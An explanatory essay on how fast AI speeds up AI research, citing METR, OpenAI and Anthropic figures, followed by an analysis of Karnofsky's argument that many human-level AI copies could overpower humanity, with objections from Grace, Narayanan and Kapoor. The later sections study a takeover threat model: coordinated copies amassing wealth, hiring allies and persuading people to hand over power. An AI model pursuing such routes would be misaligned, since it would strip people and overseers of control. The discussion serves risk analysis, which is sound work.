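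METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has avoided part of the problem by converting every input into dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how it compared AI and human work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1 percent gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 on computing and running costs. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made real gains of about 1.5 and 1 percent. At that budget, people still gained more speed per dollar. But better models have since replaced the ones tested, which also started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times.

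### How much AI research AI does now

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs, and the tasks are mostly in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

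Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR also tried some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The tasks that AI agents can complete reliably are much shorter in real research than on METR's benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80 percent success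 only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are more than 30 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes generally skilled people, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Real tasks also have unclear instructions and tools that break.

The agents are useful despite their short time horizon, since a researcher can correct a failed attempt or ask for another. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. This is a rare direct comparison of thinking and computing power, but it covers only one trade. Estimating σ would require knowing how the answer changes as computing power becomes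 scarcer.

Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The company had estimated in September that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

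These figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of code | Who wrote the code | How long people spent directing and reviewing it |
| Over 45 times as much code per engineer | The volume of code | Whether the extra code was worth having |
| 26% of research led by Claude | Who directed the work, as rated by Anthropic's own models, with people supervising | How much faster the research went |

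Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an earlier, much lower figure of the second kind, an eightfold increase for the second quarter of 2026, and warned that it almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

METR measured progress more directly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, some staff had estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

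Both numbers could be right. By Amdahl's law, making part of the work 12 times faster doubles the speed of the whole if that part took up 55 percent of the time. The same law helps explain how a company could produce 45 times as much code per engineer and still progress only about twice as fast.

The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam mentions an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power wasn't the cause, but companies also spend on staff and experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the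 evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

METR also looked for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu's second estimate predicts. According to the summary thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data came in. Progress could also continue for now even if σ is low, because Anthropic keeps adding chips.

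### A proof needs almost nothing else

Mathematics has far fewer of these bottlenecks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, guiding the approach until Claude took the lead near the end. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's maintainers certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

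The work needed computing power to run Claude, and it needed Lean, which people had spent years developing. Once those existed, almost all the remaining work was thinking, or checking that a machine could do. Nobody had to train a new model to test the idea, wait for customers or persuade an overworked colleague to read it first, so f in Amdahl's law was close to 1.

People take longer to understand the proof. The first version had 17.4 million lines, which would take 201 days to read at one line per second without sleeping. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, or 21 hours of reading at the same rate, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. The computer's check is enough to know whether the hypothesis is true, but if mathematicians also want to know why it is true, their own reading and thinking become the slow step.

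### Which limits more thinking can remove

Other fields fall somewhere between proving a theorem and building an app that needs users. How much they gain from abundant thinking depends on whether it can also reduce their other needs. Review is the easiest of these to reduce because it is also mostly thinking, and the company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its review to AI within a year. It is harder to tell whether the AI reviewers are good enough, since faults and repair costs may take years to appear.

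Experiments are harder to replace. A clever researcher can skip those that won't work, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could take over some research costs that don't currently count as labour. But testing whether a drug is safe to take for five years takes at least five years, unless a quicker test reliably predicts the result. Training a large model also takes time, and a design mistake may not show up until the model is large.

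Adoption depends on other people's time and trust, so the developer's own intelligence helps least there. Better software might win more users, and an AI system could advertise or explain it well, but if every developer has the same help, they all still compete for the same users. An AI system as able as a good programmer could therefore write an app in an afternoon and then, like the programmer, wait months to find out whether anyone wanted it.

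## Could many human-level systems overpower humanity?

One AI system as capable as a good programmer could not overpower the rest of the world, but its owner could run a great many copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that enough copies could defeat humanity even if none were more intelligent than a person. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

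### The argument from numbers

Earlier writers, including Bostrom, mostly imagined a system so far beyond people that it could out-plan any government or invent weapons nobody could resist. Karnofsky takes those arguments seriously but thinks the danger doesn't depend on them. His own argument has five premises:

1. Developers build an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer.
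2. Running the system costs far less than training it, so its owner can run hundreds of millions of copies, and later billions.
3. The copies earn money, pay for more computers and develop technology until their resources rival humanity's.
4. The copies work together against people.
5. People don't stop them in time.

Karnofsky assumes the fourth premise in this essay without defending it. He asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building systems that try to overthrow them, and then considers who would win. He compares the copies to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison shows why numbers might matter even without superior intelligence. But the copies would start out on computers that belong to someone else, while people on another planet would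 have their own farms, factories and laws.

### How many copies?

Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation human-level AI might need, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes that training the system takes 10^30 floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so

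copies that could run for a year = 10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.16 × 10^7) = about 317 million

That is over 1,000 times as many as Google or Intel employed at the time, and about 6 percent of the world's five billion people of working age. A copy can also run all day, so each could cover three eight-hour shifts, and together the copies would equal about 950 million workers.

The number of copies depends on the ratio of two uncertain numbers, the compute used to train the system and the compute needed to run one copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure with the same training run would give only 32 million copies. His training run is also ten times larger than Cotra expected anyone to be able to afford by 2036, the date he assumes. He says her central estimates for both numbers would give even more copies, but at a later date.

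The calculation also assumes that the owner uses all the training computers to run copies, and that each copy is as productive as a person. If 300 million copies all had to wait for the same experiment, or kept undoing one another's work, each would produce much less than a person.

### The same sum with current figures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 2,000 times smaller than the 10^30 FLOP run Karnofsky imagined. Using his figure for the compute needed to run each copy, that much compute could run about 158,000 copies for a year, which would match the working hours of 475,000 people on eight-hour days. But Epoch finds that training runs have grown about fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 4's release in mid-2025, they would reach 10^30 FLOP around 2030.

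Companies also have large numbers of chips for running models, so it makes more sense to count what those chips can do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) divides the number of tokens that OpenAI's models could produce in a day, about 19 trillion, by the number that matches a person's working day. Epoch estimated the second number in two ways:

- People think at roughly 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. This gives 80 million workers.
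- GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. This gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP per second for running one copy gives a similar answer. Epoch thought OpenAI could use about 10^25 FLOP per day to run models, which would support 1.2 million copies around the clock, equivalent to 3.5 million people working eight hours a day.

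OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, to run its models. The world total in January 2026 was about 15 million, or 31 times as many, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If all those chips had run models like GPT-5, they could have done the work of about 220 million people.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) had projected that the capacity to run a model of fixed size would grow 3.4-fold a year. At 3.4-fold to 4.6-fold growth a year, the estimate of 220 million would rise to roughly 750 million to 1 billion by the end of 2026. With Epoch's original confidence interval, the range would be 40 million to 40 billion.

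The May article also allows a separate check. It estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, could have produced between 500 million and 6 billion tokens per second for agents. Agents that have to keep more text in view produce fewer. Scaling this up to all chips, adding a year's growth and assuming 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day gives the last row of this table:

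| What the estimate counts | Equivalent number of eight-hour workers |
|---|---|
| The training run Karnofsky imagined | 950 million |
| The largest known training run | 475,000 |
| OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 7 million |
| All the world's AI chips, late 2026, scaled up from OpenAI | 750 million to 1 billion |
| All the world's AI chips, late 2026, from Epoch's token estimates | 46 million to 7.5 billion |

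A reasonable range for the whole world is therefore 50 million to several billion, which includes the number Karnofsky imagined for 2036. The estimates cover only work that AI can already do, so they don't count human-level systems. A system that could replace any remote worker might need more computation per token. The last row assumes a model the size of Kimi K2.6, an open model that Epoch thinks is smaller than the leading ones. The chips belong to many companies and governments, which already use them for other things, including training.

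The number of copies a company can run depends on prices as well as chips. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, a company that could afford a million copies of a human-level system one year could afford about 13 million the next on the same budget. The claim about numbers is the best supported of Karnofsky's premises.

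### Who gets the money?

Grace's objections mostly concern what an agent needs besides intelligence, such as money, allies and trust. Grace imagines that Charlotte is more intelligent than David and considers two claims. The first is that if Charlotte already has more control than David, her share will keep growing. The second is that she will gain on him even if he starts with more of everything else. Grace knows of no reason to think either claim is true in general, and points out that elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them.

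Karnofsky's copies are no more intelligent than people, so they lack Charlotte's advantage. They would have to gain resources through their numbers, and Grace doubts that this would happen automatically, since their owners wouldn't need to pay them wages. Karnofsky expects the copies to create a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one, but if people own that economy, the copies' work would make people richer.

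Defenders of the argument can reply that even a small advantage grows over time. Suppose AI systems control 0.1 percent of the world's wealth and everyone else's wealth grows by 3 percent a year. These growth rates are invented:

| Yearly growth of the AI systems' wealth | Years until they have half of all wealth |
|---|---|
| 3% | Never |
| 10% | 105 |
| 30% | 30 |
| 100% | 10 |

Small advantages accumulate only if the AI systems keep enough of what they earn. If they earned 30 percent a year but their owners took nine-tenths of it, their wealth would grow by 3 percent a year and they would never catch up. Grace allows that AI systems might take power in the long run if nothing else about their situation changed, but people would have many chances to change it over 30 or 100 years.

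Owners also have reasons to give their systems control of money. Epoch estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. An owner who approves every step loses part of that saving, and may lose customers to a competitor who doesn't. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' boutique, already controls a budget, though as an experiment rather than to save money.

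*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that powerful people don't need to be brilliant because they can hire brilliant people. An AI system could also hire people and other AI systems. Karnofsky similarly argues that AI systems could be dangerous without bodies, because he expects them to find human allies and operate machines remotely. However, hiring takes money, so the hiring argument works only if the systems have money that their owners don't control.

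Persuasion might help a system that has no money. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. Changing someone's view in a debate is much easier than getting them to hand over a company, but Grace takes seriously the possibility that AI systems could gain power through persuasion. In one of her scenarios, AI systems have no property or votes and people are suspicious of them, but they speak so movingly that there is always a risk of people giving them power, for example because the systems claim to be an oppressed minority.

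Physical resources would probably grow more slowly than the number of copies. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that software can spread almost instantly, but someone has to build each robot from physical components in a factory. A billion new copies could start work tomorrow if the chips existed, but they would still depend on people to repair power lines until there were enough robots to do it.

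### Trust, and people with AI of their own

Grace also expects distrust to hold AI systems back. A system whose aims differ slightly from its owner's does less useful work. Even a system with the right aims is a risk if nobody can confirm it has them. Suppose replacing an employee with an AI system would save a company $50,000 a year, but the system might cause a $10 million loss. The company should keep the employee if the chance of that loss is above 0.5 percent a year.

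This is a good reason for companies to be careful, but it may not be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using. *AI is not normal technology* replies that companies in a race may accept errors if that lets them move faster. A company might also ignore harm to other people, and so save its $50,000 if the $10 million loss would fall mostly on strangers.

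People will also have AI tools. An AI agent in 2022 could have produced pictures far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator. Grace therefore thinks AI systems should be compared with people who have the latest tools, which could make the systems' advantage much smaller.

An independent agent would still have some advantages over a person with a tool. It can use the final goal to guide every step, and it doesn't lose time passing work between person and tool. Grace thinks the lost time matters mostly for quick, minor tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but anyone deciding on a mortgage can take a minute to find a calculator.

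A reader of Grace's essay replied that if AI is better than people, two AI systems working together should beat a person working with one. Chess gives this some support. According to *AI is not normal technology*, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer helped. The systems Karnofsky describes are only as able as people, though, so a person might still help. It matters more whether people can rely on their AI tools. If those tools run on the same models as the systems people are trying to resist, Grace's objection works only if the tools don't side with those systems.

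### Tasks with little room for improvement

Being more capable than a person makes little difference in some tasks. Nobody can beat a good human player at noughts and crosses, and Grace suggests that forks are already about 95 percent as good as they can be. Other tasks are too hard for anyone to do much better. Weather is chaotic, so AI probably can't forecast it much further ahead than people can.

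Narayanan makes a similar point in slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*. He distinguishes three kinds of limits on human ability: computational limits, as in chess, intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. Faster computation helps most with the first kind, and he thinks most tasks aren't like chess. *AI is not normal technology* answers with a case where people had reached a human limit rather than a natural one. Human methods for predicting protein structures had levelled off at about 40 percent accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

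Forecasting may become a useful test of how close people are to the limit of what can be predicted, now that the best bots are almost level with professionals. If the bots pull well ahead, people were not close to that limit. If the bots stop at about the same level as people, either little more can be predicted or the bots have reached a limit of their own.

This objection is stronger against an argument from superintelligence than against Karnofsky's, which doesn't need the copies to be better than people at anything. But it does limit what a large number of copies can achieve. Extra skill helps in a contest only if the other side can't get it too. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as before.

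### Capability, power and institutions

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control even of AI far more advanced than today's. A growing share of human work would then consist of directing and checking AI. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects will depend on how society takes it up. They don't mean it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

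They expect this to take decades because inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to adopt them are separate processes, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides give radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, and said people should stop training for the job. The profession is still expected to grow for decades, even though Narayanan knows of no particular skill at which radiologists outperform AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

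The distinction between capability and power applies here. A system may be able to read a scan, but a hospital decides whether to act on the reading. Similarly, a billion capable copies would have only as much authority as institutions gave them, unless they found a way to take more.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, so any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in what people can do. *AI is not normal technology* objects that, by this measure, AI can never overtake people, however little the people contribute. It also argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. But institutions matter a great deal to Karnofsky's argument, because they affect how quickly the copies could gain authority.

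Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop the argument about institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They sort views of AI by whether they take seriously its potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. In their view, many AI company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only the potential seriously, while people who treat existing institutions as fixed take only the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

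Kapoor and colleagues don't want to keep every bottleneck. If AI finds promising drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, they would ask how to make testing faster without making it less safe. This makes it harder to answer Karnofsky's argument by pointing to institutions. The slow procedures that delay a medicine can also delay a hostile system, and a society that removes them to get the benefits of AI sooner may lose some of that protection. This is partly why their call for resilience, the ability of society to withstand harm whatever its source, matters. They consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks.

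### Why haven't corporations taken over?

Grace tests the usual argument for AI risk by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, such as revenue, that differ from humanity's. They can do things far beyond any individual, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, corporations would take control of the future, but most people think they cause serious but manageable problems. Unless those people are wrong, the argument is missing something.

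Grace suggests that corporations might fail to overpower humanity because they consist of people, who can restrain them, or because they aren't intelligent enough or don't pursue their goals consistently enough. She argues that anyone making the argument about AI has to explain how AI systems differ from corporations in these respects, though she doesn't claim that they will be the same.

Karnofsky's argument can explain at least one difference between a corporation and a group of AI copies. If a corporation tried to overthrow a government, many of its employees would refuse to help, resign or call the police, while AI copies that shared the aim would cooperate. A corporation also grows by hiring people who would otherwise work for someone else, whereas new copies add to the world's total labour. The equivalent of 950 million workers would be about 450 times the size of today's largest employer.

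Corporations have not always been harmless. The East India Company conquered much of India with its own army before the British government took over its rule. It had large numbers of people, weapons and a common purpose, and although the British state could restrain it, the societies it conquered couldn't. So the comparison with corporations gives some reassurance about AI systems that work inside strong institutions, but less about a population of copies that had become stronger than those institutions.

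### Which premise matters most?

Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single one could bring down civilisation. He replies that this balance wouldn't help if the AI systems shared goals that differed from people's and worked together. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of people. His reply is correct if AI systems would share such goals and cooperate, but he didn't defend that premise.

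A simple headcount shows how much depends on that premise. Let A be the number of AI workers, H the number of people, and s the share of AI workers that side against people. If the remaining AI workers help people, the hostile side is larger only if

s × A > H + (1 − s) × A

which means that

s > ½ + H ÷ (2A)

With five billion people of working age, the hostile share would have to be:

| AI workers | Share that must side against people |
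|---|---|
| 5 billion or fewer | Even all of them would not be enough |
| 10 billion | More than 75% |
| 50 billion | More than 55% |

Hostile copies can outnumber people and the copies on their side only if more than half of all copies are hostile. If fewer are, adding copies in the same proportions helps people. Headcount is a crude measure of strength, because small groups have overthrown governments, and a group that controlled weapons or electricity could do far more than its size suggests. People also wouldn't all be on the same side. But the calculation shows why the number of copies alone doesn't determine whether they could overpower humanity.

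Grace also considers how much of AI's thinking would go towards gaining power. Suppose there were a billion AI workers, half of them pursued goals, 1 percent of that half had goals of their own, and those spent a tenth of their time on gaining power. That would equal 500,000 workers seeking power full-time, about a quarter of the staff of the world's largest employer. These shares are invented, and the 1 percent may be unrealistic. Copies of one model have the same training and vary much less than people with the same upbringing can, so an unwanted goal that came from training could appear in nearly all of them or in none.

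So far, experiments on teams of copies don't show which is more likely, because people gave the teams their common goals. They also don't show whether models from different companies would share a goal, though such models often make the same mistakes. If most AI systems turned against people together, Grace's points about tools and Narayanan and Kapoor's points about human control would be much weaker, because people would be relying on those same systems.

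The dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics is more about speed. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this the group's biggest disagreement with them. The group expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that claims about what it can't do no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the idea of such rapid change in 2025, but in their 2026 essay with Bommasani, they take self-improvement seriously enough to measure progress towards it. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents.

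Warnings are also less useful if AI systems gain power quickly. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares a takeover to a civil war or revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. If AI systems gained authority over decades, owners could take it back from those that misused it and governments could change the law, but they might not have time if the systems gained it within months.

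The number of copies could grow quickly. If the world's chips can now do the work of 50 million people and their capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, they will match five billion people in about three years. If they can already do the work of a billion, it will take just over one year. The chips would still need electricity, repairs and money, which people can withhold until AI systems can provide these for themselves.
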